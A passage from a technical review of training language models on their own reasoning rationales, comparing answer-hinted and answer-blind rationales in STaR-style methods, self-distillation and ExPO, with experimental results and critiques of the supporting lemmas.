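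Telling a model to conceal the answer can increase the answer's influence on the rationale. Peng and colleagues measure this influence by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer visible. They tested open-ended chatbot queries, where the "answer" is a full response. Instructing the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in wording between rationale and answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on their normalized scale, but increased the answer's influence from 47.5 to 52.5. Having the model plan an abstract outline first reduced the influence to 33.3. SkillFactory's rule of discarding any response that contains the word "hint" may therefore remove evidence of the hint more reliably than it removes the hint's influence.

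Some of what a hint changes has little to do with correctness. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees a worked solution and scores the original model's attempts token by token. The copy gave less probability to expressions of doubt and to checking. Training the model away from the copy made its responses longer and more hesitant, whether the copy had seen a correct solution or an incorrect one. A true posterior can also shift style, for example if correct rationales happen to be shorter, but there is no reason for a wrong answer to produce the same shift. Taking the difference between the signals from a copy shown a correct solution and a copy shown an incorrect one canceled most of the shift in style.

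*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) varied the information given to the copy. Giving it only the correct answer lowered the trained model's average accuracy by 3.7 to 5.0 points, which was worse than giving it the solution to an unrelated problem. Under Bayes' rule, an unrelated solution would carry no information and change nothing. Both experiments concern a copy that scores text instead of writing it, so they are only indirect evidence about STaR.

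The loss of expressed doubt matters because the filter doesn't check for it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that suppressing doubt may leave models confidently wrong. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), two models trained on 800 of their own rationales, which were all correct but expressed no uncertainty. On the 2024 AIME, one model fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and the other from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems, and the experiment didn't involve hints. Still, it shows how training on entirely correct rationales can make a model worse.

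### How much of the training data is hinted

STaR mixes hinted rationales with answer-blind ones. Suppose it draws one random answer-blind rationale per question and, if that fails, one hinted rationale. Write p for p(y|x) and s for the hint's success rate. The answer-blind attempt enters the training set with probability p, and is then a posterior sample. The hinted attempt enters with probability (1−p)s, as a sample from the filtered proposal. The expected update is

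p × (posterior average of ∇ log p(z|x)) + (1−p)s × (filtered-hinted average of ∇ log p(z|x))

The first term is exactly the gradient of expected accuracy, so the second term contains all the proposal bias. Hinted rationales make up a fraction (1−p)s / (p + (1−p)s) of the rationales a question contributes.

| Success rate without hint, p | Success rate with hint, s | Chance of contributing a rationale | Hinted share |
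|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.101 (the example) | 0.9 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% | 99% |

For the example question, the mixture of rationales is 38% sound, 12% lucky and just under 50% answer-first. In the last two rows, a less effective hint makes a hard question appear less often but hardly changes this mixture. The bias is therefore concentrated in the questions that hints are meant to help the model answer.

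Because STaR decodes greedily, the formula describes an average over similar questions. The rationales generated without the answer are built from the model's most likely token at each step, rather than sampled at random from the posterior.

In STaR's original experiments, only about one in ten training rationales for the final CommonsenseQA model was hinted. With the hint, the model correctly answered 39% of the questions it had failed, compared with fewer than one in fifty on GSM8K. These results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of a heavily hinted training set. When *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* rebuilt STaR's procedure with newer models, the hinted share was 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 27.6% for a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

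### Exact posterior samples can still be unsound

Removing the proposal bias would not guarantee good reasoning. In the example, the model writes one lucky error for every four sound derivations, and the posterior has the same ratio, so a fifth of it is lucky errors. Exact expectation-maximization on this question alone would never change that ratio.

The proportion of unsound rationales can be much higher on multiple-choice questions. If a model reasons soundly in 5% of its attempts and otherwise picks one of five options at random, it answers correctly 24% of the time (5% by reasoning and 19% by luck), so 79% of its exact posterior samples are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues list examples of unsound rationales with correct answers from CommonsenseQA. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model gives the correct answer,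 a tree, but its rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs.

Conversely, a biased proposal can produce sound derivations more often than the posterior does. A better prompt might yield 95% sound derivations and 5% lucky errors after filtering. Bayes' rule gives 79% and 20%, so training on the prompt's output would still give a biased gradient of log p(y|x). Most developers would happily accept that bias. An unbiased gradient is only faithful to the objective, which rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them.

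The rest of the dataset partly corrects for lucky errors. A mistake that gives the right answer on one question in ten fails the filter on the other nine, while a sound method keeps passing. This may be why Phan and colleagues saw models improve even though some correct answers had wrong reasoning, although they did not formally evaluate the reasoning. Answer-first rationales don't get this correction, because the hint supplies the right answer on every question.

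### When the answer is no longer known

Training on a rationale that states the answer before justifying it doesn't hurt accuracy on that question, because the model also learns the answer and can repeat it. On a new question, a model that answers first must guess before doing the work. Suppose it would solve 60% of new questions by deriving the answer and 10% by guessing immediately. If training leads it to answer first in half its attempts, and the justification always defends the guess, accuracy on new questions falls to 35%, a drop that training accuracy would not show.

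The habit seems to carry over to new problems without hints. After training on the 935 hinted rationales, Qwen3-8B stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning on 48.7% of new problems, compared with 36.5% after training on the answer-blind set. The hinted version was also less accurate, but the gap remained on problems that both versions and the original model solved, where the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. Part of the gap comes from the measure, since the hinted version wrote longer responses and so had a longer "first fifth". Counting a fixed number of characters instead shrinks the gap to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. When the hinted version was wrong, it had stated its answer early 74.2% of the time, as one would expect if many early answers were guesses, though harder problems might produce the same pattern.

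*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a related effect when hints are inserted partway through a rationale, at points where the model has stopped making progress. Models trained on versions of the dataset with more hinting showed more "self-hinting" and repetition when they worked alone.

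## What training on hinted rationales does to a model

One can measure how much a hint harms training by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one on hinted rationales and the other on answer-blind ones. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* does this with Qwen3-8B. The model wrote two sets of correct rationales for the same 935 problems, one with the answer in the prompt and one without. The experimenters then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, with identical settings, for a single pass through the data, which took about twenty updates of 48 rationales each.

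| Test | Blind-trained | Hint-trained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The original Qwen3-8B scores 95.2 on MATH-500. Training on its own answer-blind rationales did not change that score, but about twenty updates on hinted ones lowered it by 16 points. The drop ranged from 15.6 to 16.6 points across three training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.2 to 19.2. It was zero on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest combined. The drop on AIME is larger but is measured on only 60 problems, and the hint-trained model solved about 16 fewer of them.

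Answer-blind training didn't improve the model either, so this experiment measures damage to a model that was already near its ceiling. It doesn't show whether training on hinted rationales would help a model with more room to improve.

The hinted rationales are shorter, and short training texts might harm the model by themselves. To test this, the experimenters cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its hinted counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained again. That model scored 95.0, so length alone is not the cause. But a truncated rationale keeps the exploratory style of the original, while a hinted one fits the complete reasoning into the same length, so compression may still matter.

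Part of the accuracy loss comes from responses that never finish. The hint-trained model gave no usable answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems within a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the blind-trained model. On problems where both gave an answer, the hint-trained model was still 7 to 10 points less accurate, depending on the run. Although it trained on shorter rationales, its responses to new problems were about 29% longer. The experimenters think it never learned to derive an unknown answer, so it keeps writing without converging on one.

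### The instruction matters more than the answer

The hinted prompt included the answer and an instruction to write a rationale that reaches it. To separate their effects, the experimenters kept the answer and changed the instruction.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Loss (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer shown | 95.1 | – |
| Answer shown, write a rationale that reaches it | 78.9 | 16.2 |
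| Answer shown, derive the result first and reveal it only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 | 0.7 |

With the neutral prompts, most of the damage disappears even though the model still sees the answer. These results may look slightly better than they should, because the runs used a different memory optimization. An answer-blind control with that optimization scored 96.2 in its single run, and the neutral prompts scored 2.5 and 1.9 points lower. Either way, seeing the answer does much less harm than being asked to justify it.

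This makes the 16-point figure hard to apply to STaR itself. STaR's original prompt had only the hint and worked examples, with no instruction to argue toward the answer, so it could fall anywhere on this scale. A developer who has to show the answer can recover most of the loss just by changing a sentence in the prompt.

### How much of the damage comes from stating the answer early

The experimenters next split the 935 hinted rationales into answer-first ones and the rest, and trained a separate model on each part. Problems whose answers come early might differ from the rest, so they also trained two models on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

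| Group of problems | Blind-trained | Hint-trained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted rationale states the answer early (438) | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| Hinted rationale states it later or never (497) | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

Subtracting one loss from the other gives 21.2 points. This difference-in-differences measures the extra harm from answer-first rationales after allowing for any difference between the groups of problems. It averaged 16.9 points over three runs. The answer-first rationales were also longer, so shortness can't explain why they did worse.

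Filtering out answer-first rationales closes somewhat over a third of the score gap between the hinted and answer-blind sets, but discards nearly half of the hinted data. Models trained on the remaining 497 rationales averaged 85.1 over three runs, compared with 78.9 for the full hinted set and 95.1 for the answer-blind set. Hinted rationales that state the answer later are still worse training data than answer-blind ones.

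Removing one line worked better than removing the whole rationale. The experimenters deleted only the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 answer-first rationales, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2 to 88.8, closing 83% of the gap to the blind-trained model. The 64.2 is the lowest of three runs on the unedited rationales (the others scored 66.0 and 71.8), so the true recovery is probably a little smaller. Even so, this is the best evidence that the early statement itself causes most of the harm, because the rest of each rationale stayed the same.

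A rationale that states its answer late may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the computation that produced the answer. A model could rely on the given answer throughout without stating it for 20,000 characters. Neither answer position nor test accuracy would reveal this, and none of these experiments examines the model's internal computation.

### Other models, teachers and tasks

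The same comparison on seven other models gave losses of 1 to 30 points on MATH-500. The last column shows how much the hint raised each model's answer-first rate, which the experimenters could measure before training.

| Model | Untrained | Blind-trained | Hint-trained | Loss | Rise in answer-first rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 26.6 |
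| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.99. For four of the models, the experimenters predicted the loss from the answer-first rate before they knew it. The closest prediction was 17.4 for Llama-Nemotron-8B, which lost 17.6, and the furthest off was 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8. A developer could therefore screen a model by having it write a few hundred rationales with and without the answer. However, eight models is a small sample, and six of the rows come from a single training run each.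 The experimenters also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise (45.5). Both of its trained versions fell below 5% accuracy, so they had no meaningful loss to compare with the prediction.

Hinted rationales from one model also harm another model trained on them. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on Llama-Nemotron-8B's hinted rationales than when trained on its answer-blind ones. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the gap was 10.2 points. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on Qwen3-8B's hinted rationales, but the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so the average is unreliable.

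For programming, the "answer" in the prompt was a complete reference solution, and a rationale passed the filter if its code passed the tests. Qwen3-8B scored 58.8% on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, after training on 379 such rationales, compared with 68.3% after answer-blind training. On HumanEval+, a similar test, it scored 9.2 points lower after hinted training, but that difference is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Fragments of the reference solution appeared early in 13.0% of the hinted rationales and 1.3% of the answer-blind ones. Here, too, truncating the answer-blind rationales did not hurt performance.

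The experimenters found no loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the hint-trained model scored 40.2 and the blind-trained one 37.6. On a sample of the general-knowledge test MMLU, they scored 54.0 and 54.8. The experimenters conclude that hints do harm only where a task needs a derivation, but this evidence is weak. Their untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond, while Peng and colleagues measured 58.1 for the same model in thinking mode, so something in the test setup probably lowered all the scores. Both trained models had also seen only mathematics in training, so the result doesn't show the effect of training on hinted rationales for multiple-choice questions, where STaR's hints added 3.7 points.

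### When only the failures get a hint

In STaR, the model gets a hint only on problems it failed to solve. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* rebuilt that procedure and compared training on the full mixture with training on its answer-blind part alone. Including the hinted rationales lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2 to 91.2 for Qwen3-8B, where they made up 45.8% of the mixture, and from 92.2 to 90.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where they made up 27.6%.

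The losses were 4.0 and 1.5 points, smaller than the 7.4 and 2.0 points expected if damage were proportional to the hinted share. The experimenters suggest that the rescued problems offset some of the damage by contributing new content. The model still did worse with the added rationales than without them.

MATH-500 is a poor test of whether training on hinted rationales helps. Hints are meant to help with questions the model can't solve, and Qwen3-8B already solved all but 24 of the 500 problems. A fair test of STaR's reason for using hints would measure accuracy on problems like the ones the model failed to solve.

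The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had more room to improve. Its score rose from 79.6 to 82.4 with training on hinted rationales alone, and to 89.7 with answer-blind training. A developer who tried only the hinted version would have seen a gain and might have missed the larger one. But the starting score is doubtful, because *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports 92.2 for the same untrained model on the same test. If the lower figure reflects unfinished responses or badly formatted answers, a little fine-tuning of either kind could have fixed those problems without improving the model's mathematics.

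That paper also reports a more extreme version of the experiment on this model. The model wrote 800 correct guided rationales, with a full worked solution and its reasoning in the prompt, and 800 correct unguided ones without it. Training on the unguided rationales lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 92.2 to 90.9. Training on the guided ones lowered it to 65.5, and lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.8 to 20.2. The direction matches the Qwen3-8B result, but the experiment did not control for length, and the guided rationales averaged about 2,000 tokens while the unguided ones averaged about 12,000.

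The paper's explanation is that the model learns to express less doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, unguided rationales contained words like "wait", "perhaps" and "check" about 183 times each, and guided ones about 9 times. When the prompt held only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning behind it, the count was still 160. A hint therefore seems to suppress doubt in proportion to how much of the reasoning it reveals, and a bare answer reveals less than either form of the solution. In a separate run, penalizing these words during GRPO training lowered accuracy, although less than training toward the solution-guided copy did. Doubt therefore matters, but for bare answers the early statement of the answer looks like the larger factor, since deleting one line restored most of the lost accuracy.

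### Hiding the answer, or planning around it

Peng and colleagues found that telling a model to conceal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording between rationale and answer, which they call lexical anchoring, but strengthened the answer's influence on each next token, which they call trajectory anchoring.

A third measure, probabilistic anchoring, is the fraction by which the rationale reduces the answer's surprisal under the model. The measure suits the paper's open-ended chatbot queries better than mathematics, where a sound derivation should make the answer predictable. Concealment lowered it slightly, from 52.3 to 50.6 on a normalized scale.

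They draw on psychology to explain the stronger influence. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. A model that must avoid an answer would likewise have to keep track of it while choosing every token.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Trajectory anchoring rose by about 11% when a 4-billion-parameter model scored the rationales and by about 2% when Qwen3-8B did. An earlier measure also showed a rise, but most of it vanished when the measure was recalibrated against answer-blind text. That measure turned out to track length and formatting, and was retired. Tests of the model's internal workings are left to future work.

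Their own fix has the model write a skeleton first, so that it has something other than the answer to aim at. The skeleton has 6 to 12 steps, each with a label such as "plan", "infer" or "evaluate" and a short description of the operation without its result ("calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full rationale from the skeleton, with the answer still in the prompt. Probabilistic anchoring fell to 40.8, and the other two measures also fell. In a stronger version, they fine-tune the model that generates the rationales to follow the format reliably.

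They trained several models on rationales for 100,000 chat queries, all written by a much larger Qwen3 model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Source of rationales | ArenaHard (chat) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain hint | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hint, conceal the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
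| Same, with a threat of punishment | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned generator | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Concealment helped a little on single-turn chat and hurt in long conversations, while skeletons helped on every test. But each trained version did far worse on AIME than the untrained model. The table has no row for answer-blind rationales, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the hint and how much from training on chat queries with little mathematics.

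A smaller experiment, with 16,000 queries, does include that comparison. Scores on ArenaHard, which tests open-ended chat, were 45.2 for answer-blind rationales, 44.0 for plain hinted ones, 48.2 for skeletons and 55.1 for the fine-tuned version. The plain hint thus lowered the score by about one point, while skeletons raised it by three. The hinted methods also had polished reference answers to work toward, which may explain part of the gains.

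The skeletons failed badly on mathematics. In *CoTranslator*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write rationales for about 285,000 mathematics problems and trained six smaller models on them. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 43.3 with answer-blind rationales, 34.7 when the generator saw the answer and was told to conceal it, 30.8 with the added threat, and 12.4 with skeletons. The order was the same for all six models. Tang and colleagues attribute the skeletons' low scores to the method's origin in instruction-following tasks. The original skeleton prompt also specifies something "less expansive than a long chain of thought", which may be fine for chat but removes most of the searching that a competition problem needs.

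### Results since July 2026

Apart from the skeletons, Tang and colleagues' October paper provides the closest thing to an independent replication. Answer-blind rationales outperformed concealed-answer ones by 5.5 to 8.6 points across their six models. Their concealment prompt resembles the derive-first prompt that lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.3 points on the easier MATH-500, so the effect sizes are roughly consistent. However, their comparison is less controlled, because the answer-blind rationales came from an existing public dataset and they did not control for length.

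They also propose repairing hinted rationales by rewriting them. They collected 35,700 pairs, each with a hinted rationale and a verified answer-blind one for the same problem, and trained a 4-billion-parameter "translator" to turn the first into the second. For two models of the same size, training on translated rationales retained 95% of the accuracy of answer-blind sampling with an estimated 36% of the compute. Qwen3-8B benefited less, with translation raising its score from 34.7 to 36.1, still far below 43.3. The gains were much larger with a different generator, Kimi-K3, which tended to leak the answer early. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 after training on Kimi-K3's concealed-answer rationales and 26.2 after training on the translated versions.

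Related damage appears even when no model writes a hinted rationale. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* In this method, a copy of the model with extra information scores the attempts the model makes without seeing the answer. For programming problems, the copy saw a successful attempt and feedback from the tests. Earlier work had reported gains from this method after training and testing on the same problems. On separate test problems, Qwen3-8B lost 2.5 points with self-distillation and gained 3.7 with ordinary GRPO. In mathematics, showing the copy a reference solution hardly changed its predictions, and most of the reported benefit came from copying the way the model writes in its thinking mode.

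One result suggests the opposite. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-0.6B to write rationales from a question and its answer, using the original model's successful answer-blind attempts as examples. Korman kept a rationale only if the original model reached the correct answer after reading it, then fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that passed. The method was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. On puzzles the model had solved at most a quarter of the time, single-attempt accuracy rose from 8% to 19%, and the method beat training on answer-blind successes at every mixing ratio Korman tried.

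This differs from a STaR hint in two ways that probably matter. The generator learned from answer-blind rationales instead of following an instruction to justify an answer, and Korman measured success on hard questions, where answer-blind sampling helps little or not at all. Countdown is also a favorable case because the answer is an expression that contains most of the solution, such as (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) for a target of 24. The advantage over answer-blind training was smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is a single number.

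## The argument that hinted rationales help on hard questions

Most of the damage in the fine-tuning experiments occurred in models that could already solve nearly all the test problems. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, start from the opposite case, a small model facing problems it almost never solves. On the hardest level of MATH, the dataset of competition problems that MATH-500 samples from, their model solved 23% of test problems within four attempts when its training included hinted rationales, and 2% when it trained with GRPO alone. They arrived at the idea independently of STaR and offer their theory to explain why STaR's hints work.

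### Two tests for a useful rationale

When every attempt at a question fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so a rationale has to come from somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues propose that a useful rationale should have two properties. It should have a relatively high probability p(z|x) under the current model, and it should make the correct answer more probable than the model's own attempts do. The second property corresponds to a high L(z), where L(z) = p(y|x,z) is the probability of the correct answer after rationale z.

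They argue that on hard questions the model's own attempts are likely but have a low L, while expert solutions, which have a high L, are unlikely. Hinted rationales are supposed to be likely and have a high L. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chat model, assigned its own hinted rationales a much higher likelihood than expert solutions. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found more correct steps in the hinted rationales than in the answer-blind ones.

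The second property follows from the objective. Since p(y|x) is the average of L over the model's rationales, it rises when probability moves from a rationale with a low L to one with a high L. But a rationale that opens with "The answer is 19" has an L close to 1 whatever comes next, so a high L, like passing the correctness filter, doesn't show that the reasoning is sound.

In an example that illustrates the problem, a box holds three cards that are black on both sides, two that are red on both sides and one with a side of each color. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the model must find the probability that the other side is also red. Without a hint, the model answered 1. With the hint, it reached the correct answer, 4/5, and correctly counted four of the five red sides as belonging to all-red cards. But it also stated that the box has six sides in total (it has twelve) and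 that the red side might come from "4 different cards, each with 2 red sides". The paper's main text shows an abridged version of this rationale with every step marked as correct.

### What the lemma proves

Zhou and colleagues back the second property with a lemma, which states that rationales conditioned on the answer lead to it at least as often, on average, as answer-blind ones. The proof takes two lines. Let E be an average over the prior p(z|x). Bayes' rule weights each rationale by L(z)/E[L], so

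posterior mean of L = E[L · L] / E[L] = E[L²] / E[L]

E[L²] − (E[L])² is the variance of L, which is never negative, so E[L²] / E[L] ≥ E[L]

The improvement equals the variance of L divided by its mean. In the egg example, L is 1 for three rationales and 0 for two, so E[L²] and E[L] are both 0.20. Their ratio, the posterior mean of L, is 1, compared with a prior mean of 0.20. When the rationale determines the answer, the lemma reduces to the statement that rationales selected for being correct are correct.

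The second step of the proof uses Bayes' rule, so the lemma applies to rationales sampled from the Bayesian posterior. The method instead samples what the model writes when the answer is in its prompt. The paper, like STaR, uses one symbol for both distributions, which makes the lemma appear to cover the method. A hinted model could write "as given above, the result follows", which would be useless to a model without the hint. It could also state the answer in the first line of every rationale and achieve a higher L than the posterior does. Hinted rationales probably do raise L in practice, but this has to be measured for each model and prompt.

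### Do likelier rationales teach more?

The argument for the first property concerns how much one training step on a chosen rationale z̄ improves expected accuracy. To a first approximation, the improvement is proportional to

Σ_z p(z|x) L(z) ⟨∇ log p(z|x), ∇ log p(z̄|x)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The term in the sum that pairs z̄ with itself is proportional to p(z̄|x). Zhou and colleagues argue that the other terms are negligible, because the gradients of unrelated texts are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. If so, training on a rationale that the model is very unlikely to write achieves almost nothing.

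They support this with a second lemma about a simplified model. Each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π. The gradients of the scores are perpendicular and have the same squared length C. For two different responses j and k, the inner product is then

C (Σ_l π_l² − π_j − π_k)

The lemma states that this inner product decreases as π_j rises, when π_j is below one half. The paper interprets this to mean that the cross terms fade for unlikely responses, which is backwards. As π_j falls, the inner product rises, reaching C(Σ_l π_l² − π_k) at π_j = 0, which is generally not zero.

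The cross terms can dominate. Suppose a question has three possible responses: a wrong one with probability 0.9, a familiar correct one with probability 0.099 and a rare correct one with probability 0.001. In the simplified model, a step on the rare response improves accuracy by 0.073, in units of C. Only 0.002 of that comes from its own term, and the rest comes from the overlap with the familiar correct response, because the step mostly lowers the score of the wrong response, which raises the probability of both correct ones. A step on the familiar response improves accuracy by 0.161, only about 2.2 times as much, although that response is 99 times as likely.

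The cross terms between questions also cannot be negligible. The test problems are not in the training set, so any improvement on them has to come from overlap between the gradients of different questions. An extreme example is the claim that training on one example can match training on a whole dataset, which *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the surprising claims about reinforcement learning. This would be impossible if the cross terms were negligible, though it is unclear when the claim holds.

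Likelihood is also a poor way to detect the bias that hints introduce. In the earlier example with four kinds of rationale, the hint made answer-first rationales 500 times as common. That is a difference of 6.2 nats in log-probability, or about 0.01 nats per token in a 500-token rationale, which is far too small to notice in a comparison with expert solutions. Changing a sentence in the prompt was enough to remove most of the damage to Qwen3-8B, which undercuts Zhou and colleagues' further argument that the hinted and answer-blind distributions must be close because their prompts differ by only a few tokens.

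### Hints as preferred responses

The paper tests hinted rationales in two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to a frozen reference model. ExP-DPO uses a hinted rationale as the preferred response and an answer-blind attempt as the rejected one. The offline version generates both once, from the initial model, and the online version regenerates them during training. The scores below are pass@4 percentages.

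| Model and test | Offline, hinted | Offline, expert | Online, hinted | Online, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Hinted rationales outperform expert solutions in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Llama on MATH with online training, where expert solutions are 3.4 points better, although the paper describes the advantage of hinted rationales as consistent.

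Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit of online training to fresh hinted rationales, which stay likely under the model as it changes. But online training also raised scores by 5.6 to 14.9 points when it used expert solutions, which can't be refreshed, compared with 4.5 to 10.3 points when it used hinted rationales. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from refreshing the rejected responses.

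With expert solutions, the training loss fell almost to zero while accuracy barely improved. The paper attributes this to the very low starting probability of expert solutions, which means a small increase is enough to reduce the loss. But DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, so the starting level cancels out. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to tell human writing from its own by style. Hinted rationales might offer a similar shortcut, since all of the preferred responses and none of the rejected ones were generated with a hint.

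The table shows that hinted rationales usually beat expert solutions as preferred responses. It has no row for the untrained model or for correct answer-blind rationales, so it doesn't show that hinted rationales are better than what the model could find by itself.

### Hints alongside GRPO

ExP-GRPO adds one term to the GRPO objective:

β log p(z̃, y|x)

Here z̃ is a hinted rationale, y is the correct answer and the weight β is 0.04. The hinted term is ordinary fine-tuning on a hinted rationale, without an importance weight. It applies to every question, whereas STaR uses hints only after a failure. It also attaches the correct answer to whatever rationale the hinted model wrote, so the objective has no correctness filter. If all the answer-blind attempts fail, their rewards cancel out, but the hinted term still gives the model something to learn.

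The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by difficulty level. "GRPO with expert solutions" replaces the hinted rationale with an expert one.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExP-GRPO, 4 attempts | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions, 4 attempts | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
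| Untrained, 64 attempts | 97% | 88% | 75% | 32% | 4% |
| Untrained, 128 attempts | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

Level 5 has 1,324 test problems, so the gain from 2% to 23% is about 280 problems. The model trained with hints also solved more Level 5 problems in four attempts than the untrained model did in 128. That would be hard to explain if hints only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

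Larger models gained less. On MATH as a whole, the hinted term added 18.4 points over plain GRPO for Qwen at three billion parameters and 5.1 at seven billion. For Llama, it added 14.5 points at three billion and 7.0 at eight billion. The larger models had less room to improve, but they were also trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, so size isn't the only difference.

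The results also depend on β, the weight of the hinted term. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.5 made the results worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to relying too much on imperfect rationales, and lowering it to 0.01 slowed learning. If the code follows the formula, the effective weight is larger than 0.04. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, but the formula doesn't do this for the hinted term, so a 300-token hinted rationale would have an effective weight of 12 (300 × 0.04).

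The baselines are a more serious concern. When each level is weighted by its number of problems, the untrained model solves 50% of MATH with 64 attempts per problem, about the same as plain GRPO with four. That looks low, since the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 75.5% for the untrained seven-billion-parameter version, presumably with one attempt per problem. In the ExPO experiments, that larger model scored 78.1% after GRPO training, probably with four attempts, because the three-billion-parameter scores in the same comparison match the four-attempt averages. Either GRPO barely helped the larger model or the test setup missed correct answers.

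Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, not including ExPO, also understated the untrained model's score. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Poor answer parsing or unsuitable sampling settings can cause such errors, and training that only fixes the format can then appear to improve reasoning. Format alone wouldn't easily explain why the ExPO gains are concentrated on levels 4 and 5, unless harder problems also led to responses that were too long or answers that were harder to parse. The difference between hinted and expert rationales is more trustworthy than the size of either gain, because both were tested with the same setup.

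### Why hints helped here and did harm elsewhere

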